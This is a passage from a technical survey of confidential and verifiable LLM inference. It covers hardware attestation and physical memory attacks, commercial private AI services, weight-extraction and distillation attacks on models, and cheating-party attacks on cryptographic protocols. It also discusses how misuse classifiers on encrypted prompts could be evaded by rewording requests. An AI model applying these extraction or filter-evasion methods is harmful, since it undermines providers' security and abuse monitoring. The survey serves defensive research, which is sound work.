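Attestation can show that the machine loaded the expected software and the weights M = [[2,1],[0,3]], but it doesn't cover the arithmetic that follows. If a fault turns the output (17,21) into (17,22), the attestation report is still valid, but Freivalds's check would catch the error. The hospital infers that the answer is right because the expected software on a working chip normally gives right answers. With a proof, the hospital doesn't need to rely on the chip, but the proof doesn't stop the provider from keeping a copy of the record.

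The measurement also dates from the machine's startup, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the software through a bug.

The weights usually sit in a file that the software loads after it starts, so the measurement covers them only if the software contains the file's hash and refuses to run anything else. Otherwise a provider could load a smaller model into approved software. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of generative models, assuming that the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU work as described and that nobody physically tampers with them.

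### Keys, firmware and memory traces

The hospital has to trust the chip maker, which, according to Sakurai, knows either the signing key or the secret that the chip derives it from. The maker could therefore sign a report for a machine with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, suggests that a government could get everything it needed by demanding the keys from the chip maker and network access from the cloud company. The post calls this speculative. It also notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, but such letters can demand only certain customer and financial records, so a court order would be the likelier way to get a signing key.

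The firmware that starts the server is another weak point because the cloud company controls it. AMD's design assumes that this firmware may be hostile. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a 2026 attack in which hostile firmware left part of the chip's memory routing unlocked. The server's owner could then read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports without opening the case.

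The owner can also learn about a prompt without reading any memory. AMD's *TDXRay* summarizes research in which the host traced which parts of memory a machine protected by Intel's TDX used, and when. The software that splits a prompt into tokens looks up pieces of text in a table, and the entries it reads depend on the words. The matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time use the same memory whatever the text is. AMD considers such tracing techniques already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections, and it advises developers to write programs whose memory use and timing don't depend on secrets.

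### Public logs of software builds

A matching measurement shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. The published version could itself leak the prompt.

Several services keep a public log of their software. The provider adds the hash of each build before using it, and can't delete or change old entries. The client's device refuses any build that isn't in the log. A provider that made a special build to copy one hospital's records would have to add it to the log, where anyone could notice the extra entry and ask what it was for. The log has the same purpose as a public commitment to a model's weights.

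Outsiders can't tell what a build does from its hash. If the provider also publishes the program file, specialists can reverse-engineer it, but this is slow. Source code is much easier to inspect, but it helps only if anyone can compile it and get the same hash. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google publishes the firmware for the protected virtual machines it rents out but not the source code, so outsiders can't compile it and compare hashes.

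Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. In 2026 a researcher at Sentry Security inspected it and found a flaw that let an attacker place files on a server while it started up, as Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports. The files could redirect the server's logs to the attacker. The logs included token counts and response times, which revealed the length of a prompt. Attestation would not have revealed the change, because it measured the installed software but not every file that could alter how the software behaved. The researcher tested the attack only in the research copy of the system that Apple provides. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty and fixed the flaw.

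### Services that use it

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centers, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that its devices will trust only software it has approved, that it will publish every program file, and that researchers can test live servers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in use. For parts that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen or forged signature isn't enough to pass. Apple was still phasing in these protections during a summer preview.

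In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a cloud service that runs its Gemini models for phones. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists suggestions on the Pixel 10 and summaries in the Recorder app as early uses. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The request then passes through AMD-protected machines to Google's AI chips (TPUs), and an automated filter in another protected machine checks the reply before it goes back to the phone.

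The phone encrypts the request to a fixed Google key without checking an attestation report itself. An internal Google system allows only servers that have passed attestation to use the matching private key. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". However, Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues found strong protection against a rogue employee but noted that Google as a whole could authorize a modified server that copies the data. They consider this unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware can build in a leak.

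If one company designs the AI chips, runs the data center, writes the software and checks the attestations, it could leak client inputs without another company's help. Apple's arrangement with Google, Intel and Nvidia is better in this respect, because a leak could need more than one company to cooperate. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service, but the AMD-based platform was outside the review's scope. At launch, Google's public log contained only hashes, and Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

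In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a similar service for WhatsApp designed to summarize messages without Meta being able to read them. Anthropic published research on confidential inference the same year, on protecting both users' data and model weights. TikTok released the code for its Private Verifiable Compute in December 2025, so other companies can run it on their own servers. Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, give a private chatbot as an example of its use but don't mention a product that relies on it.

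Most of the services not built on a company's own AI chips depend on Nvidia's protected mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out that parts of it are proprietary and undocumented, which makes it hard for researchers to check Nvidia's promises.

### How much speed it costs

Protected hardware is fast because the GPU computes on decrypted data, as it normally does. The extra work comes from encrypting data that moves between chips, including the processor's commands to the GPU.

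Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, well-configured software lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, while standard software on one GPU lost 35% to 39%. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, and their simplified model of a language model needed about 181 commands per step. Sending the commands one by one made a step take 2.41 times as long as without protection. Recording them in advance and sending them together reduced this to 1.04 times. Both researchers work at a confidential-computing company, but their comparison uses the same models and machine, and they report the poor results too.

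Other tests used Nvidia's older H100. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the server handled more text at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), throughput fell by 15.0% for a small model and 17.5% for a larger one. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected server's speed instead of the unprotected server's, which is the usual baseline. The first word also arrived 22% to 28% later, but this mostly reflects a growing queue, because the server was receiving several times as many requests as it could handle. In a test with a fixed number of requests in progress, replies generally took 9% to 16% longer.

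These losses are small compared with those of the alternatives. Even if protection reduced speed by 40%, the price of a request would rise only from a tenth of a cent to about a sixth of a cent. Computing on encrypted data would raise it to about ten dollars. Anderson and colleagues conclude that any practical AI service has to compute on readable data for the foreseeable future. Masks and pairs of servers have narrowed the gap since then, but masks need a trusted machine close to the provider's GPUs, and the paired servers must be run by companies that don't collude. For a large model at commercial speed and price, protected hardware is still the only option that a hospital could use on its own with a single distant provider.

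### Attacks on the memory

Unlike the ElGamal scheme, server memory encryption doesn't use fresh randomness for each write, so writing the same value to the same memory address twice produces the same ciphertext. Anyone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can notice the repeats and sometimes work out the values.

Intel's older PC chips varied the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on servers to raise the memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB.

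In 2025 researchers published three attacks that place a small device between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the researchers broke | Cost of the equipment | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, an older protection for single programs, on servers with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | under €50 | KU Leuven |
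| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Chuang and colleagues |

All three attacks need physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system, and that the attack itself takes three minutes. The Ritual engineer's post gives a time of about 15 minutes. A company that owns its servers already has both physical access and control of the operating system.

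The most serious result was the theft of a signing key. With a key from one fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own, so a language-model chat application appeared to run on a protected GPU when it didn't. The hospital in the example would have completed all five steps, found nothing wrong, and encrypted the patient's record to a key that the attacker could read. The attacker wouldn't need to break into a data center, because the stolen key could come from a server they had bought.

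The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice for the two earlier attacks, though it recommends a setting on its newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on the later attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption with a software update, so the weakness will last as long as the chips do. In December 2025, AMD did fix a different physical attack, on its security processor, though it considered that one out of scope too (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

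How much this matters depends on who might attack. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The Ritual engineer argues that an attacker at a large data center would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, and that several people would know about it. Both can be true, since people may witness an attack that leaves no trace on the machine. But the guards work for the operator, so they don't protect a client against the operator.

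### Proving who guards the machine

The signed report in the example doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run Google Cloud's published firmware on a TDX machine at home and get a report that looks like one from a Google data center. At the time of the post, Google was reportedly working on a way to tell the two reports apart.

Intel has proposed that a server's owner sign a certificate for each processor it controls. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The organization that guards the server signs each processor's unique identifier, and the client checks that it matches the one in the attestation evidence. This added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. A signing key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from.

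This is a sensible defense against strangers who impersonate a well-guarded provider. It doesn't protect clients from the provider itself, because Sakurai assumes that nobody can attack the organization's own machines. A client that uses trusted hardware to avoid trusting the operator must therefore still trust the operator's physical security. Intel similarly advises clients to understand who physically protects the machines they rely on.

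Song objects more broadly that attestation moves the client's trust from the provider to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels, whereas a proof lets the client be sure that an answer is correct without trusting either company. This is a strong argument about correctness, but Song's system reads the client's prompt, so it doesn't replace the privacy that hardware gives.

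### Adding a check that doesn't depend on the chip

A service can combine attestation with a proof. The protected machine runs the model and makes the proof, so the hardware hides the record from the provider and the proof shows that the answer is correct. Someone who broke the chip's protection could read the record but couldn't pass off a wrong answer as correct. Making the proof is slow, however, and would cancel most of the speed that makes the hardware attractive.

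With an open-weight model, Maverick's verification-only mode would remove the need for a proof. If the server were a protected machine and sent its matrix products to the client through the encrypted channel, the provider would see neither the prompt nor the products. The download for each token would be too large for a phone on a mobile network but manageable for a hospital with a fast connection.

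The hospital could also rerun a small sample of its requests on another machine it trusts, using a method such as DiFR. Protected hardware makes it harder for the provider to guess which requests the hospital will check, because the provider can't read any of them.

These additions protect the answer but not the data. To keep the record private even if one chip is compromised, the hospital could use secret sharing to split it between an Intel machine and an AMD machine owned by different companies. An attacker would then have to break both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recommends this kind of protection against governments that can compel an operator, and accepts the extra time and network traffic.

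If the hospital sent the whole record to several protected machines, it could compare their answers, and a single honest machine would be enough to expose a wrong one. But this would weaken privacy, because each machine would hold the readable record and an attacker would need to break into only the weakest one to read it.

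## Can the client's data and the provider's model both stay secret?

Most of the methods that take little extra computation, such as Maverick's masks, assume an open-weight model. A company that sells access to a secret model wants to protect its weights too, so the full list of requirements is longer:

- The provider can't read the client's input or the answer.
- The client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.
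- The client can check that the committed model produced the answer.
- All of this holds even if the client or the provider cheats.

Nobody appears to have met all four for a large language model without relying on a chip maker or on companies that promise not to collude.

### Why the requirements conflict

In vPIN and Maverick, the client applies the activation functions itself, so it sees the input and output of every layer and can work out the weights from them. If the client sends (1,0) through the layer M = [[2,1],[0,3]], it gets back (2,0), the first column of M, and if it sends (0,1), it gets the second column. Recovering a layer with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 different input vectors, but a language model sends every token of a prompt through every layer, so about 17 prompts of 1,000 tokens would expose the whole model. Riasi and colleagues leave the provider's privacy to future work.

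Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this problem, because the server applies the activation functions and the client decrypts only the final result. But the noise in that result depends on the weights. In the whole-number scheme from earlier, a ciphertext is a digit plus a multiple of 10 (the noise) and a multiple of the client's key, 1001. Suppose a curious client encrypts 0 twice, with noise of 10 and 100, as 3,013 and 4,104. The server applies the weights 2 and 1 and returns

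2·3,013 + 1·4,104 = 10,130.

This leaves a remainder of 120 after division by the key. Its last digit is the correct answer, 0, and its other two digits, 1 and 2, are the weights. The server can hide them by adding a large random multiple of 10 to the result. Cryptographers call this property circuit privacy. The proof must then also show that the server added only noise. A cheating client could also use more noise than the rules allow, so the provider would want the client to prove that its ciphertexts are well formed.

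### Copying a model from its answers

Even with a perfect proof and perfect encryption, the client receives the model's answers, which it can use to copy the model. If the toy layer were the whole model, the client could recover it with two queries.

Larger models also reveal some of their weights if the provider returns the scores used to choose each word. Suppose the last layer turns two internal numbers, a and b, into scores for three words: a, b and 2a + 3b. A client that receives the scores (5,7,31) and (1,4,14) can solve two equations to find the weights 2 and 3. In a real model, the client learns the last layer only up to a change of coordinates. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with recovering part of the weights of commercial language models in 2024. The queries cost them less than $20 for two small OpenAI models.

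A developer can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training a weaker model on its answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not say what the exchanges cost. At a tenth of a cent to ten cents each, the total would be about $16,000 to $1.6 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

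A zero-knowledge proof would not have prevented any of this, since the laboratories needed only the answers. It doesn't even protect text that the provider withholds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted a model's hidden reasoning in 2026 by manipulating their conversations with it, without breaking any encryption.

### Defending a model that receives encrypted questions

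The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could match. *Caliber* (2026) finds that heavy legitimate users and distillers overlap in how much they ask and what they ask about. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), each request may look harmless, and evidence of extraction builds up only over many requests. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI write in a joint advisory of September 2026 that Chinese AI companies also split their requests across several cloud providers, resellers and proxies, some of which remove information about the user.

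Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defenses against copying. In their main comparisons, the attacker sent 1,000 questions to a model with about 70 billion weights and used the answers to train one about a tenth of that size. The defenses worked better against some attacks than others. They fall into groups that encryption affects differently:

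- Detectors look for suspicious patterns in the questions. A provider that can't read the questions can't run one in the ordinary way.
- Some methods alter the answers, either to make them poor training material or to plant a signal that a copy would inherit. A proof that the committed weights produced the exact answer fails once the provider edits it, so the proof would have to cover the editing rule too, with any secret key as part of the witness.
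- Lineage tests put questions to a finished model and compare its behavior with the original's. They work even if every question was encrypted, but only after somebody has made the copy and the provider has found it.

Withholding the model's reasoning is another defense against distillation that works without reading prompts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods reduced the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes these safeguards as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. A server that computes on encrypted data could withhold the reasoning in the same way. Maverick's client sees every token as the model produces it, so the server could not hide the reasoning from the client.

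### Clients that break the protocol

Many systems for two-party inference split each intermediate value into two shares, one held by the client and one by the provider, and assume that both follow the protocol. A client that cheats can learn far more than the answers.

Suppose the hidden value is 21, and the client's share, 60, and the provider's share, 62, add up to it modulo 101. The activation step takes both shares, subtracts 20 from the hidden value, replaces any negative value with zero, and gives each side a new share of the result.

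1. The client reports 40 instead of 60. The activation step works on 1 instead of 21, and the result is 0.
2. The client does the same for every other value, so the layer's whole output is zero whatever the model computed.
3. The client adds 1 to its new share of the first value. The next layer now receives (1,0).
4. If that is the last layer, the client's answer is the first column of its weights.

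The client has in effect chosen the input to a middle layer of the model. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl et al., 2021) showed that a cheating client could learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers. The attack worked against many leading protocols and on much deeper networks than earlier attacks could handle.

One remedy is to give each share a tag that the client can't forge. If the provider secretly chooses 9 and 13, the tag for the share 60 is 9·60 + 13, which is 48 modulo 101. A cryptographic protocol gives the client this tag without revealing 9 or 13. To report 40 instead, the client would need the tag 70, which it can't calculate.

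MUSE resists cheating clients but assumes an honest provider, so the client still has to trust the answer. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues built SIMC for the same threat a year later. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, addresses the opposite threat, a provider that may deviate from the protocol or use a poor model. It lets the client verify the model's accuracy while both sides keep their data private.

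A protocol that resists cheating by both parties, as Shark is meant to, would close the gap between these systems. Even then, the provider could use different weights for each client unless the protocol also checks the weights against a published commitment.

### A server that smuggles out the weights

Providers that lack enough computers of their own may rent them. Sperling and Kulkarni, in *SONNI* (2025), consider a rented server that computes on the provider's weights and the client's input, each encrypted under its owner's key. Neither the provider nor the client can decrypt the result alone, so each contributes a partial decryption, and only the client sees the answer.

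The provider helps decrypt a result it can't read, so a dishonest server can return the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The provider then helps decrypt the weights as usual, and the client reads them. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. If the provider checked the result first, it would learn the client's private answer.

Their remedy, SONNI, hides test values among the client's data:

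1. The provider puts secret test values in spare slots of the client's ciphertext and shuffles the slots. It shuffles the weights to match and assigns random weights to the test slots.
2. The server computes every slot without knowing which ones are tests.
3. The provider multiplies the encrypted result by random numbers and helps the client decrypt this disguised version. The client sends back a hash of the test results.
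4. If the hash is right, the provider reveals the random numbers and the client recovers its answer.

With two test slots out of 1,024, a server that stole one weight per request would have about a 1.5 in 10^28 chance of getting all 32,768 weights of a small model undetected. Its chance of stealing 1% of them, or 328 weights, would be (1,022/1,024)^328, or about 53%. Sperling and Kulkarni's conclusion that stealing even 1% of a modern model is very unlikely therefore doesn't hold for their own small example. With 32 test slots, the chance of stealing 1% falls to about three in 100,000, so a provider should use many more than two.

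That calculation assumes the server guesses, but a server that conspires with the client can do better, as the attack on VERITAS showed for similar tests. Suppose the test values lie between −1 and 1 and the client fills its own slots with 100. Under encryption, the server divides every slot by 100 and raises it to the fourth power, which gives 1 in the client's slots and at most a hundred-millionth in the test slots. The server can use this pattern to put weights in the client's slots while barely changing the test results. SONNI rounds the test results before hashing them, to allow for encryption errors, so the tiny difference would probably disappear. To prevent this, the provider would need proof that the client's values lie in the normal range or that the server did the agreed computation.

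SONNI's check also serves only the provider. The client gets no evidence about which model answered.

### Systems that promise to protect both sides

The 2024 paper by Wu, Homsi and Zhang, whose title includes "confidential and verifiable", describes a system in which the client supplies the weights. This suits a hospital that owns a model and rents computers to run it, but it does not help a provider that wants to keep its model secret from the hospital.

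Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, aims to hide prompts and replies from the cloud provider and the weights from the client. A protected virtual machine masks the data, the provider's ordinary GPU multiplies the masked data by the weights, and the protected machine removes the mask from the result. The machine can do this without the weights because the two sides prepare a set of public mask vectors and their products with the weights, and each mask is a secret mixture of those vectors.

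Using more public vectors hides the client's input better but reveals more about the provider's weights. Suppose the input has two entries and the only public vector is (40,60). The protected machine has M·(40,60) = (39,79), which gives two equations about four weights, so the weights stay partly hidden. But every mask is then a multiple of (40,60), and the provider can cancel it by taking three times the first entry minus twice the second, as in the attack on Bruhns and colleagues' scheme. With a second independent vector, the masks would cover the whole input, but the machine could solve for all four weights.

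If the input has d entries and the system uses m independent vectors, the provider gets d − m unmasked equations about every token, and the protected machine gets m equations about each row of weights. Raising m therefore hides more of the input but reveals more of the model. Talaria requires m to be smaller than d, yet its privacy argument assumes the masks cover the whole input. In tests, attacks that had recovered more than 97.5% of tokens recovered 1.34% on average against Talaria. That is encouraging evidence about those attacks, but the equations suggest that a provider who first cancels the masks could recover more. Talaria also assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and it doesn't let the client check the answer.

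*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) comes closer to the full list. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, and several computers receive shares of both the weights and the input. The computers check the weights against the commitment and stop if there is a mismatch. After computing the answer in shares, they commit to the input and the answer and either sign the record or make a proof. The model's owner checks the signature or proof without seeing the data, then adds its own signature, and the client checks the whole chain. The client has to trust the computers to compute correctly unless they provide a proof. Both sides' privacy still depends on the computers not colluding.

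Protected hardware is the practical choice for large secret models. The provider releases its weights and the client releases its data only to a machine whose attestation both accept. If the provider owns the machine, the client's data is more exposed to a physical attack. If another company owns it, the weights are at risk as well as the data.

The table shows what the main designs are meant to guarantee. Even where it lists the weights as hidden, a client can still try to copy the model from its answers.

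| Design | Hides the input from the provider | Hides the weights from the client | Lets the client check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (Wang) | No | Yes | Yes |
| vPIN (Riasi and colleagues) | Yes, if the provider follows the protocol | No | Yes |
| Maverick, private mode (Merbaum and colleagues) | Yes | No, the weights are public | Yes |
| MOSAIC | Yes, if the trusted GPU is secure | Yes, on the same condition | No |
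| Scheme of Gupta, Katz and Miers | Yes, if the two servers don't collude | No, the weights are public | Yes |
| SIGMA | Yes, if everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes with the dealer | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| MUSE | Yes, if the provider follows the protocol | Yes, even if the client cheats | No |
| SONNI (Sperling and Kulkarni) | Yes | Partly | No |
| Talaria | Partly | Partly | No |
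| System of Wu, Homsi and Zhang | Yes, if one server is honest | No, the client supplies them | Yes |
| *Holding Secrets Accountable* | Yes, if the computers don't collude | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with a proof |
| Protected hardware | Yes, if the chip resists attack | Yes, on the same condition | Only by trusting the chip |

### Policing prompts that the provider can't read

In most of these designs, a provider that can't read prompts can still charge by the token, because it sees the lengths of the prompt and the reply. Riasi and colleagues point out that the client can use a proof to detect overcharging.

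Misuse is a much harder problem. Companies look for people who use their models to plan cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and when they find a suspicious account, their staff read its conversations. Even with readable prompts, this can be slow. OpenAI traced the first activity in the distillation campaign it reported on September 30, 2026 to early July. If the prompts had been encrypted, the company would have had only account details, message lengths and timing.

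Alternatively, the provider could run a classifier, a small model that recognizes dangerous requests, inside the protected computation. Google's Private AI Compute already has a filter that checks replies in a protected machine. Servers that hold shares could run a classifier on them and reveal only a yes or no. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server could compute an encrypted 1 for an acceptable request and 0 for a dangerous one, then multiply the answer by it. The client would receive the answer if the request was acceptable and 0 if it was dangerous, and the provider would never learn which.

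If the provider doesn't receive the classifier's result, it can't ban the account, and the client can reword its request until one gets through. If the provider does receive the result, it can learn about the prompts. For example, a malicious provider could train the classifier to flag patients with diabetes. Publishing the classifier would let clients rule this out, but attackers could then practice against it on their own machines. As a compromise, the provider could commit to one secret classifier for all clients and let an independent auditor inspect it.

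If the provider's staff may read any flagged prompt, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand would expose about ten patients a month at a hospital that sends 10,000 records in that time. A classifier that judges one request at a time would also miss most distillation, since each request looks ordinary. To catch a distillation campaign, the protected machine would have to store information about prompts across many accounts, which would be valuable to an intruder.

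In vPIN and Maverick, the client does part of the computation and could leave out the classifier. This matters less with open-weight models, because anyone determined to misuse one can run it without a filter on rented machines.

A provider could reasonably accept unreadable prompts from a hospital with a signed contract, in return for a verified identity, a limit on requests and a promise to hand over records if a court asks for them. A provider seems much less likely to offer the same terms to anonymous users of its most capable model.
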